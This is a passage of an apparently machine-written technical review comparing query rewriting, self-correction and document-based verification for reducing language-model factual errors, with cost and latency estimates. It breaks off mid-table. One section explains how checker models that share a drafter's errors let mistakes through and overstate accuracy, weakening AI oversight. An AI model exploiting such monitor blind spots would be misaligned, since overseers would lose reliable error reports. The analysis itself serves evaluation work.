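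The remainder was larger for some models. On the 50 MMLU questions where Qwen2.5-72B's answer was the wrong one, it favoured its own answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. But if most of the problem is that the judge can't answer the question, hiding the author's name or adding a second model of similar ability will not solve it.

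### Two models, one mistake

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share errors.

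Some of this agreement may reflect faults in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on a right answer that is marked wrong, and this would happen more often with accurate models. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Neither explanation makes a second model more useful as a check on tempting errors.

The effect on a checking system is easy to calculate:

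undetected errors as a share of all answers = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that the checker misses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A checker model that misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause, lets through 20 wrong answers, or 2% of the total. Now suppose that half of the errors are slips, which the checker still misses 20% of the time, and the other half come from false facts that both models have stored, which it always misses. It then lets through 60 wrong answers (10 slips and all 50 shared errors), or 6% of the total, which is three times as many as before.

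Language models can be lenient judges of other models' answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models mark written answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although those models scored only 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. If the written answers were no more accurate than the multiple-choice ones, the judge accepted at least about half of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and about a third of Llama's. Across nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

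Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though this comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since an operator may not know in advance which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that doesn't show that the group knew the answers, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right one about 99% of the time.

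### When memory and documents disagree

A checker that reads documents can keep a false fact from memory when the document is right, or accept a false document when its memory is right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records. They altered the answer in the accompanying passage by varying amounts and compared each model's reply with its answer from memory.

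All six models were far more likely to accept a false passage than to reject a true one. When a model's answer from memory was right and the passage was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. When the passage was right and the answer from memory was wrong, the six models kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time.

The models rejected implausible values more often than plausible ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the passage gave that correct dose, but also to 45 mg when the researchers had altered the passage to say so. It ignored a passage that gave 300 mg. A model is therefore more likely to accept a small error in a document than an absurd one, and a small error in a drug dose can still do harm.

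Newer models can rely even more on the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these two models answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models tested gave the false answer less often for facts about well-known subjects. With Llama 4 Maverick, for example, the rate was 84.6% for the most obscure third of the subjects and 53.8% for the best-known third.

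These rates overstate how often the documents misled a model that knew the correct answer. Many of the subjects were obscure, so the model may not have known it. A sentence placed before a question can also look like an instruction to answer from it. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rates were lower when the models had already given an answer, which suggests that drafting an answer before reading makes them rely more on memory. But the second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious.

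*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents persuade models least on facts that change over time, where memory is most likely to be out of date. Memory can also interfere with reading. In *MemoReason* (2026), researchers replaced varying shares of the real names in documents with fictitious ones. The accuracy of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell as the share of replaced names rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A news report about a familiar company with a new chief executive also mixes familiar and unfamiliar names, so models may find it harder to read correctly than a report about an unfamiliar company.

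#### Choosing between them

Always trusting the document is a poor rule if the search is unreliable. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) took about 1,000 questions from four test sets and used Google to fetch ten web passages for each. Roughly 70% of the passages did not contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% from memory and 55.5% with the passages. On 19.2% of the questions, only one of the two methods was correct, and in 47.4% of those cases it was memory. Always choosing the correct answer in those cases would have raised accuracy to about 64.6%.

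Astute RAG tries to make that choice as follows:

1. The model writes down what it remembers about the question as a short passage, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this to the retrieved passages and labels each one as memory or retrieved.
3. The model groups the passages that agree and sets aside irrelevant ones.
4. It proposes an answer from each group and picks the one it considers most reliable.

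In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it wrote from memory named Zachary Levi, as did one retrieved passage, but four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, correcting its own error. With Astute RAG, Claude chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, and its overall accuracy rose to 61.7%. In another test, where none of the retrieved passages were helpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below memory alone, while Astute RAG scored almost as well as memory alone.

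The labels had little effect. When Wang and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and rose by 0.7 on TriviaQA. Overall, the labels added 0.6 points, or about six questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this test to Claude, but the figures match their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If they are Gemini's, ordinary RAG scored 53.7%, Astute RAG without labels 58.6% and the full method 59.2%, so the other steps produced nearly all of the improvement.

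A label that only separates memory from search results gives little reason to prefer either, since each was right about half the time when they conflicted. The publisher's name is more informative, but a model can rely on it too much. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that when models that process both images and text judged an article's credibility, the news outlet's name could outweigh the evidence in the article. Telling the models to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence cut this effect by 89% on one measure. That instruction would be wrong for a short factual claim with no evidence attached, because the publisher's record may be the only basis for judging it.

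### When a model checks its own work

Developers increasingly use language models to check the work of other models, or of copies of themselves, because people can't read it all. A checker that shares the model's errors misses more of them than an independent one, so it makes the model look more accurate. In the example with 100 wrong answers, the independent checker flags 80 and the one with shared errors flags 40. Anyone who relied on these counts would put the error rate at 8% in the first case and 4% in the second.

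To detect this, a person has to check a random sample of the passed answers as well as the flagged ones, because the passed answers contain all the missed errors. If the checker raises no false alarms, a sample of 500 passed answers would contain about 11 errors with the independent checker and about 31 with the other, which is a noticeable difference. The reviewer also needs a source of truth other than the model, such as a reference work or a test that runs the code.

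Developers can estimate a checker's miss rate before relying on it. Tsui's results suggest that planted errors make this estimate too low, and errors from an unrelated model may do the same, so the best test uses mistakes that the drafting model itself made on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of model and judge this way. Chen and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on the kinds of task where the judge itself performs poorly, since it is most likely to defend a wrong answer there.

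Checking answers with another company's model should help somewhat, but perhaps less each year. When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They warn that people may hand more checking to AI just as models' errors become harder to spot and more alike. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models released by early 2025, so the finding may not hold for current models doing longer work.

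The method of checking may matter more than which model does it. A copy of the model that only rereads a draft is likely to accept the draft's errors. It has a better chance of catching them if it has to run a program, answer a narrower question without seeing the draft, or compare a claim with a document.

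## What does each approach cost in time, model calls and money?

Running a program or looking up a document catches more errors than rereading the answer does, but it adds delay and expense. Even a quick correction step can take longer than writing a one-line answer. With a long answer, the same step may add a barely noticeable delay or several minutes, depending mainly on how much extra text the models write and how many steps have to run one after another.

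The time to first word is measured from when the user sends the question to when the first word of the answer appears. The time to final answer is measured from the same start until the user has the complete final version. A model call is one request to a language model, and a correction step may need one call or dozens. Providers charge by the token, and the tokens a model writes (output) usually cost several times as much as those it reads (input). Output is also slower, because a model can read a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time.

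### Delay formulas

The time for one call is roughly

T(n) = start-up time + n / writing speed

where n is the number of output tokens and the start-up time covers the network, any queue and the reading of the prompt. The time to final answer is then:

- no correction: T(answer)
- query rewriting: T(rewrite) + T(answer)
- self-correction: T(draft) + T(critique) + T(revised answer)
- verification: T(draft) + T(list of claims) + searching + checking + T(revised answer)

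Query rewriting delays the first and last words of the answer by the same amount, however long the answer is. Self-correction writes the answer twice, so its delay grows with the answer's length. Verification can run the searches for different claims in parallel, and then 40 searches take about as long as the slowest one. The checks can also run in parallel. But the system must finish the draft before splitting it into claims, and must wait for the verdicts before editing it, so running steps in parallel shortens only the searches and checks.

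### One short answer and one long one

Suppose each call takes 0.5 seconds to start, the model writes 50 tokens a second and a search takes one second. The one-line answer has 20 tokens and makes one claim. The 500-word answer has 650 tokens and makes 40 claims. A rewritten query takes 25 tokens, and a critique takes 50 for the short answer and 200 for the long one. The verifier writes 25 tokens to state each claim, which also serves as the search query, and 25 for each verdict. Self-correction and evidence checking both then write the whole answer again, and the user sees nothing until the model starts writing that final version.

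| Approach | One line: first word | One line: complete | 500 words: first word | 500 words: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 13.5 s |
| Query rewriting | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 1.5 s | 14.5 s |
| Self-correction | 2.9 s | 3.3 s | 18.5 s | 31.5 s |
| Verification, claims in parallel | 4.4 s | 4.8 s | 36.5 s | 49.5 s |
| Verification, one claim at a time | 4.4 s | 4.8 s | 114.5 s | 127.5 s |

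Rewriting the query adds one second in both cases, which more than doubles the wait for the short answer but lengthens the wait for the long one by only 7%. If the long answer's claims are processed in parallel, searching and checking take two seconds in total. The slow steps are listing the claims, which takes 20.5 seconds because the model is in effect writing the answer out again in smaller pieces, and producing the revised version, which takes 13 seconds. An editor that replaced only the faulty sentences would save most of those 13 seconds.

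Running steps in parallel saves time but no money. The long answer takes one model call without correction, two with rewriting, three with self-correction and 43 with verification, which also needs 40 searches. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o, the model in the QueryBandits experiments, was $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the uncorrected answer costs about 0.65 cents. Rewriting adds 0.05 cents to that, while an answer with self-correction costs about 1.9 cents in total. An answer with verification costs about 12 cents if the verifier reads 400 tokens of evidence for each claim and searches cost $1 per thousand. The verified answer takes less than four times as long as the uncorrected one but costs about 18 times as much.

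These figures assume that no model reasons at length before it replies. If every call began with 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, each would take 20 seconds longer, and even a query rewrite would delay the first word of the answer by 21 seconds. An operator who uses a reasoning model for the answer will usually want a faster model for the helper calls.

### What QueryBandits spends on a question

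Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, the revised version of the QueryBandits paper, count the tokens at each stage.

| Stage | Median tokens | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original question (input) | 16 | 19.3 |
| Feature tags (output) | 110 | 110.0 |
| Rewriter's input | 26 | 29.3 |
| Rewritten question (output) | 18 | 28.1 |
| Answering model's input | 64 | 91.3 |
| Answer (output) | 70 | 157.8 |
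| Judge (input and output) | 162 | 252.3 |
| Total for a question | 493 | 688 |

Once an operator stops the bandit's learning, the judge can go, which removes more than a third of the tokens.

Cho and colleagues put the cost at about $0.00035 per question at GPT-4o prices, but this looks too low. The input for tagging, rewriting and answering totals 140 tokens on average, which alone costs $0.00035 at the list price. The output of those stages averages 296 tokens in total and costs another $0.0030, so the published figure probably leaves it out. Including output but still excluding the judge, a question costs about $0.0033, of which tagging and rewriting account for $0.0015 and answering for $0.0018. The input count also seems to omit the instructions, since the rewriter's median input is 26 tokens but each of the five rewriting instructions is more than 40 words long.

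Tagging and rewriting are still cheap, at a fraction of a cent per question, or roughly $1,500 per million questions. The delay, which token counts don't measure, may matter more to users. The paper describes the overhead as minimal but reports no times. At the speeds assumed above, tagging a typical question would take 2.7 seconds and rewriting it 0.9, adding a 3.6-second wait before an answer that takes only 1.9 seconds to produce.

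Most of that delay comes from choosing the rewrite. The tagger uses 110 tokens to label 17 yes-or-no features. A string of 17 ones and zeros would carry the same information in far fewer tokens. A small classifier such as RoBERTa, which HalluciBot uses to predict risk, could also tag the features without generating text.

### Why some fact-checkers take 40 times as long as others

Li and Flanigan timed RAC against CRITIC, RARR and EVER on biographies. They report the delays as multiples of the time an uncorrected RAG answer takes. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for a version that used the same model and documents as RAC.

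| Method | Time | Tokens | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected RAG answer | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| RAC | 3.9× | 3× | 1 |
| CRITIC | 8.1–10× | 21× | 3 |
| RARR | 70× | 21× | One per question, with several questions per sentence |
| EVER | 98–150× | 13× | 3 per sentence |

If the uncorrected answer took five seconds, RAC would take about 20 seconds, CRITIC 40 to 50 seconds, RARR nearly six minutes, and EVER between eight and twelve and a half minutes. The RAC paper's claim that RAC cuts delay by a factor of 2 to 40 is based on comparing RAC, which takes 3.9 times as long as the uncorrected answer, with the fastest other method, CRITIC (8.1 times), and the slowest, EVER (150 times).

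RAC is 40 times as fast as EVER in its original form and about 25 times as fast as EVER's faster version, which corrects the sentences after the draft is complete.

The searches explain these differences in time better than token use does. RARR and CRITIC use the same number of tokens, yet RARR takes at least seven times as long, and EVER is the slowest although it uses fewer tokens than either. RARR also has to rerank the results for every question, and EVER needs 30 searches for a ten-sentence biography. CRITIC needs only three, but it has to finish each round before starting the next. When the draft came from RAG, RAC needs no new search because the system has already fetched the documents.

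RAC also checks all the claims in one call. It needs another call to list the claims, a separate call to correct each false claim and one more to revise the answer. A draft with three false claims therefore takes six extra calls, and the three corrections can run at the same time.

The multiples depend on the search engine and on how well each program runs its steps in parallel. Li and Flanigan say they allowed for all the parallel processing the earlier methods offer. They had already published the same delays in 2024, so faster models and search tools may have changed them since.

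The extra time does not always improve accuracy. On GPT-3.5-Turbo's RAG drafts, the faster version of EVER scored no higher than RAC, although it scored higher than RAC on drafts written without retrieval. Li and Flanigan left EVER out of a test on 100 long GPT-4o answers because it was too expensive to run.

### Faster checking

VeriScore, a 2024 tool for measuring how factual a long answer is, handles each claim separately, which takes time. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 checkable claims, it makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches and makes 23 more calls to check the claims against the results. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces all 37 model calls with one. It searches once for each sentence, puts the results and the whole answer into a single prompt, and has a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model list the claims with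 a verdict on each.

| | Searching | Model time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |

The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, but the average times in the table give a 4.5-fold one. The higher figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual answers. Fewer searches also cut the search bill by 39%.

Searching takes more than half of the remaining time. The fourteen searches take 13.5 seconds, or about one second each, which suggests that the program runs them one after another. Running them in parallel could cut the total to 10 or 11 seconds.

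VeriFastScore is faster than VeriScore but somewhat less accurate. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave the opposite verdict on about 18% and missed 15%. Its overall scores for answers still correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, so it works well for comparing models, where errors in both directions partly cancel out. Correction, however, requires accurate individual verdicts, because each wrong one can lead to a bad edit. VeriFastScore also finds errors without fixing them, and Rajendhran and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use.

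Putting many claims into one prompt also saves input tokens. The search results for one answer total about 4,000 tokens, so sending them all separately with each of 23 claims would take about 92,000 input tokens for the search results alone, instead of 4,000.

#### Searching less often

Searches for related claims often return the same pages. *EAVer* reports that in earlier checkers between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links found for an answer were repeats. A cache that stores results for reuse under the exact wording of a query will miss many of these repeats, because differently worded queries return the same pages. EAVer avoids nearly all of them by searching for whole groups of claims, and the model keeps a short summary of the evidence in the prompt for later claims.

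The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, but the search counts are averages over this set and a second one. The balanced score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported claims. SAFE is another checker that searches separately for every claim.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Balanced score | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
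| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

EAVer had the highest score with a fifth of VeriFastScore's searches, but it may not be faster. The model pauses for each search until the results arrive, so three searches in a row may take longer than 15 at once. The search count also leaves out model calls.

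Claude Opus 4.8 performed nearly as well as EAVer without searching. On the second set, though, it accepted 69% of the unsupported claims, compared with 42% for EAVer. The labels in that set come from VeriScore rather than people, so some of Claude's apparent errors may be labeling errors. A large model may also cost more per answer than a small one that runs three searches.

EAVer also saves searches through its gate, which skips groups of claims that the model is confident about. FaStFact, another fast checker, also tests the model's confidence before it searches, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), and extracts claims from larger chunks of text instead of single sentences. The average delay with a gate is

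average added time = time for the gate + share of cases selected × time for the full step

If a one-second gate sends a fifth of long answers to the 36-second check from the worked example, the average added time falls from 36 seconds to 8.2. This saving is worthwhile only if the gate selects the answers that most need checking. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted about 89% of unsupported claims on both test sets, so it would be a poor way to decide which claims can go unchecked.

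### Hold the answer or show it at once?

When a system checks an answer after drafting it, the operator has to choose between holding the draft until the check is complete and showing it at once, then correcting it on the screen. Query rewriting avoids this choice. In the worked example, holding the 500-word answer delays the first word by 36 seconds.

Showing the draft first works better for long answers than for one-line answers, because people read much more slowly than models write. When the verdicts arrive after 36 seconds, someone reading at 240 words a minute has read about 140 of the 500 words, so most corrections can still appear before the reader reaches the errors. Readers may see errors in the opening before they are corrected, but a system can reduce this problem by checking the first paragraph first and marking text that it hasn't checked yet. A reader will finish a one-line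 answer, and perhaps close the window, before any check could end.

Suppose 5% of answers contain an error that the check would fix, and one reader in ten acts on such an error before the correction appears. Holding every answer until the check finishes then prevents one bad outcome per 200 answers, but adds 36 seconds to each answer, or two hours in total. The delay is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia. If a program will act on the answer immediately, such as by sending an email or making a payment, the system has to hold the answer because a later correction can't undo the action.

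A third option is to release the answer one checked sentence at a time. At the same assumed speeds, a 20-word sentence with two claims would be ready after about 4.5 seconds. The model can keep drafting while the checks run, so later sentences should be ready before the reader reaches them. But if an early sentence is wrong, the model may already have written more that depends on the mistake.

EVER's original design avoids this by finishing each check before the model writes on, but the model then has to wait for every check. Twenty-five such sentences would take nearly two minutes, compared with 13.5 seconds for the unchecked answer. In Li and Flanigan's measurements, EVER took 150 times as long as a plain answer when it corrected during writing and 98 times as long when it corrected afterwards. The second version also used RAC's documents, which explains some of the difference, since the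 same change cut CRITIC's time by about a fifth.

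## What happens when the approaches are tried on the same task?

Gains reported in separate papers don't show which of the three approaches works best, because the papers use different models, questions and scoring rules. Rephrasing raised GPT-4's average by 25 points on ten tasks that were mostly puzzles, and EVER raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's biography score by 23, but we can't predict from either figure how the method would do on the other's test. Starting accuracy also matters, because a stronger model makes fewer errors for the same step to correct.

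The approaches also differ in how many responses they need. Huang and colleagues, who tested self-correction without an answer key, had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer school maths problems and then debate their answers. After two rounds of debate, and nine responses per problem in total, accuracy was 83.0%. This was slightly better than the 82.5% from a vote over three independent answers, which was the comparison in the original debate paper. A vote over nine answers, the same number of responses as the debate, reached 88.2%.

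Huang's review recommends that comparisons of search strategies use the same document collection, score evidence-finding and answering separately, and count searches and model calls. A brief search of recent preprints found only partial comparisons. None tested query rewriting, self-correction and checking against documents on the same questions, with or without equal budgets, though such a study may exist.

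### A better first instruction, or a revision afterwards?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of input-side and output-side correction is a writing task from the Self-Refine experiments. The model is given 20 to 30 words and must write a text that uses all of them. The original first instruction did not clearly require every word, while the feedback step asked the model to find the missing ones. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first instruction asking for a paragraph that includes "ALL of the above concepts", and ran both versions on GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of the required words that appeared.

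| First instruction | First answer (1 call) | After revision (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Every word clearly required | 81.8% | 75.1% |

If an answer had to include 25 particular words, a model given the original instruction would include about 13 of them, and revision would add two more. Given the clearer instruction, the model would include about 20 in a single call, but revision would then lose one or two, perhaps because rewriting a paragraph to fit in a missing word can push out another.

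This is strong evidence for stating a known requirement at the start, but weaker evidence for query rewriting in general, because the researchers wrote the better instruction themselves and knew how the answers would be scored. An automatic rewriter has to infer what the user left out. The word "paragraph" may also have led to longer texts, which have room for more of the required words. Revision would probably have worked better if a program had given the model an exact list of the missing words, rather than leaving the model to find them.

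### The same correction with different evidence

In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared corrections based on a model's memory with corrections based on documents, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They took 819 news summaries from a collection built by altering details in summaries, such as by changing a "troubled" start-up to a "triumphant" one. GPT-4o mini corrected them using Chain-of-Verification or RARR, two methods in which a model generates questions about a draft and uses the answers to revise it. The answers came from the model's memory, one of three search engines, or the original news article. A judge model scored the results out of 100.

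| Evidence | Chain-of-Verification: overall | Chain-of-Verification: factuality | RARR: overall | RARR: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 50 | 45 | 65 | 62 |
| Google excerpts | 56 | 50 | 67 | 56 |
| Bing excerpts | 49 | 46 | 69 | 60 |
| DuckDuckGo excerpts | 47 | 42 | 60 | 49 |
| Passages from full web pages (range for the three engines) | not reported | not reported | 63–64 | 50–51 |
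| Original article | 70 | 63 | 75 | 67 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that search worked better than memory for both procedures, but in their table only three of the nine search settings score higher than memory overall, and only two score higher on factuality. Their conclusion fits better with a second measure, in which a model trained to detect contradictions found less conflict with the reference summary than with memory in eight of the nine search settings, and the same amount in the ninth. Some of that reduction may be because the text had drifted off the subject. When RARR used passages from full web pages, its output often neither agreed nor disagreed with the reference.

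The original article gave the best scores with both procedures, so good evidence helps. Search probably did poorly because that evidence was hard to find. Memory may also have had an unusual advantage, because the articles date from 2023 and GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its training data could have included many of the stories.

The choice of procedure mattered at least as much as the choice between memory and search. RARR scored 5 to 20 points higher than Chain-of-Verification when both used the same evidence. RARR's instructions included six worked examples, whereas Chain-of-Verification had none and often produced much longer text. In one case, Chain-of-Verification wrote that the head of Ozy Media had been arrested and then that there was no information about the arrest. Twenty-five people who rated ten summaries from each system also preferred RARR's.

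The results table has no score for the uncorrected summaries. The altered summaries differed from the correct ones by only a few words, so a system that changed almost nothing could score well. Without a score for the uncorrected summaries, it is unclear how much of RARR's lead came from correcting errors and how much from leaving the text alone.

### Invented software packages

Code offers a more objective test, because a package either exists or does not. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) covers Rust, a programming language whose shared packages are called crates. Models sometimes write code that refers to a crate nobody has published. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

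The researchers compared two remedies on three open models, using 2,794 coding tasks. With RAG, the model received descriptions of the five most relevant packages from a list of 10,000 popular ones. With self-refinement, the model checked the names of the packages it had used and rewrote the code, up to three times, if it judged that one was invented. The table gives the share of package references that did not match a known package.

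| Model | No correction | RAG | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.9% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| OpenCoder | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |

Self-refinement did better than RAG with all three models, but it included an input-side correction. Before drafting, the model was told to write the names of standard-library components in full. The RAG version also included a list of ten component names that models often misuse, so the experiment compares two combinations of measures.

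The counting method could also have favoured self-refinement. The most common "invented package" was `thread`, which is part of Rust's standard library. A program that has imported it can correctly write `thread::spawn`. Zheng and colleagues say their detector treats the name before a double colon as a package, and they mention no check for an earlier import. They regard these cases as real mistakes, in which the code uses a component without importing it. But if the detector also counted correct code, an instruction to write `std::thread::spawn` would lower the measured rate without removing any invented packages. Such miscounting would also help explain why the rate stayed near 20% for models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters.

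Neither remedy involved checking the finished code's package names against the official registry. Zheng and colleagues avoided checks after drafting because an attacker may already have registered a name the model invented, and the lookup would then succeed. A lookup would still catch invented names that nobody has registered.

### A benchmark of correction methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, the broadest comparison. It covers self-correction from memory, correction with outside tools and trained correction, but not query rewriting. Each of its seven test sets has about 100 questions. The table shows gains over a plain prompt, averaged over several models. The last column, calculated for this report, averages the published results on HotpotQA, CommonSenseQA and three maths sets.

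| Method | GPQA (expert science) | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no correction | −2.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Chain-of-Verification, from memory | +18.9 | +4.1 |
| Self-Refine, from memory | +22.1 | +5.2 |
| Reflexion, without tools | +0.7 | −13.8 |
| Reflexion, with tools | +8.3 | +5.2 |
| RARR, with documents | +18.3 | +4.2 |

The large gains on GPQA are doubtful. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the average before correction was 18.6%. The scoring program probably could not read many of the first answers, and a second pass may simply have reformatted them, as in Chen, Qu and Wang's experiments.

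On the other five sets, the better methods improved results about as much when working from memory as when using outside help. RARR also gained more on competition maths (7.7 points) than on HotpotQA's factual questions (4.7 points), although documents should matter more for facts, so some of its gain probably came from having a second attempt. Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on a failed attempt before trying again, did much worse without tools. However, its designers built it to use tools, and Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers without them.

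The benchmark also reports recovery and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and RARR corrected 51.3%. However, Chain-of-Verification changed 6.7% of the right answers to wrong ones, compared with 4.5% for RARR. Since Claude's initial accuracy was 88.3%, those rates imply a gain of about 0.2 points for Chain-of-Verification and 2.0 for RARR. Documents seem to have helped mainly by preventing bad changes. But with about 100 questions, Claude had only about a dozen wrong answers, so a single answer could shift the recovery rate by eight points.

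The results for trained correction do not show how much the training itself helped, because Tie and colleagues compare four trained models, built on four different base models, with a single set of baseline scores. SuperCorrect's reported gain of 28.5 points on competition maths, for example, includes any advantage from starting with Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised for maths.

RARR appears to use 533 tokens per maths problem, compared with 791 for an uncorrected answer. Since RARR has to read and revise such an answer, its count probably leaves out the tokens used to write the draft.

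### Effects on originality

A correction method can also change how varied a model's output is. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested Chain-of-Verification, RAG and DoLa on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. With DoLa, a model picks each word by comparing the predictions of its later and earlier layers. One test used 199 programming problems and measured the share of techniques in each solution that did not appear in about 30 human solutions. The other measured the variety of wording in short stories.

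Chain-of-Verification raised these scores for most models, typically by 2% to 8% and by 12.5% at most. DoLa usually lowered them, by up to 8%. The changes with RAG ranged from −5% to +3%, with no clear trend. Banerjee and colleagues tested RAG only on the programming problems. All these changes are relative, so a 12.5% rise would raise a score from 20 to 22.5.

The programming measure counts an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work. Separate scores for solutions that were correct and obeyed all the constraints hardly changed with any method. Chain-of-Verification therefore made the programs more unusual without making them noticeably more accurate.

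RAG may have had little effect because the problems are written as stories, while the documents were mostly tutorials and technical references. Rewriting the query to name the underlying algorithm might have turned up better material, as with the theorem searches, but the experiment did not test this.

### Questions with a false premise

False premises are a useful test case because a system can check every claim in its answer and still accept a mistake in the question. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a pipeline around Llama 3.1 8B that works as follows:

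1. The model answers from memory and scores its confidence in each claim. If confidence is high enough, the user receives this answer.
2. Otherwise, the system searches trusted sites for the subject, and then the wider web if necessary.
3. It discards irrelevant documents, and the model answers again using the rest.
4. It checks the new answer's claims against the documents. If too few have support after both searches, it apologises instead of answering.

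A judge model preferred the pipeline's answers in 62% of 586 comparisons and the plain model's in 11%. The pipeline still accepted some false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed that this was his second, though it was his first. The question mentioned a win, so the pipeline searched for one, and the documents it found supported almost everything in the answer because Messi had won in 2022.

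Haque and colleagues attribute about 14 of the pipeline's 65 losses to this kind of error. The true number of errors is probably higher, because they examined only the cases where the judge preferred the plain answer. If both systems accepted the same false premise, the result would usually be a tie, which they did not examine.

Haque and colleagues call for a check before retrieval that tests whether the question makes sense and sends questions with false premises to a separate refusal step. For the Messi question, the check could first look up how many World Cups Messi has won. They did not build this check, so its benefit is untested. Their pipeline also relied mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, which makes it a limited test of what verification can do.

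A premise check would also make mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of false premises but wrongly rejects 4% of sound questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, it catches 40 and rejects 38 sound ones, so nearly half of its rejections are wrong. If 390 of the 1,000 have a false premise, it catches 312 and wrongly rejects only about 24. A test set with many false-premise questions will therefore make the check look much better than it would be in ordinary use.

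Haque and colleagues say that 39% of the questions in FreshQA, one of the sets in the experiment, have false or unresolved premises, or about 58 of the 150 they used. They also count 116 of the pipeline's 150 outputs as correct denials, so about half of those denials must concern questions without such premises. Some may be correct "no" answers, but others could be refusals of questions that had an answer.

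### Do the gains add up?

If two methods fix different errors, using both should help more than using either alone. Li and Flanigan's results allow a direct test, because they ran RAC, which checks a draft against the results of a single search, with and without RAG. On GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies, the gains mostly overlapped. With RAG alone, 6.6% of the claims were unsupported, and adding RAC lowered this to 6.3%. RAC removed about 44% of the errors from drafts written without retrieval. If it had removed the same share from the RAG drafts, about 3.7% of the claims would have been unsupported.

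The results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, are more mixed. The table gives accuracy as measured by BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each answer with lists of true and false reference answers.

| Model | Neither | RAG only | RAC only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 70.4% |
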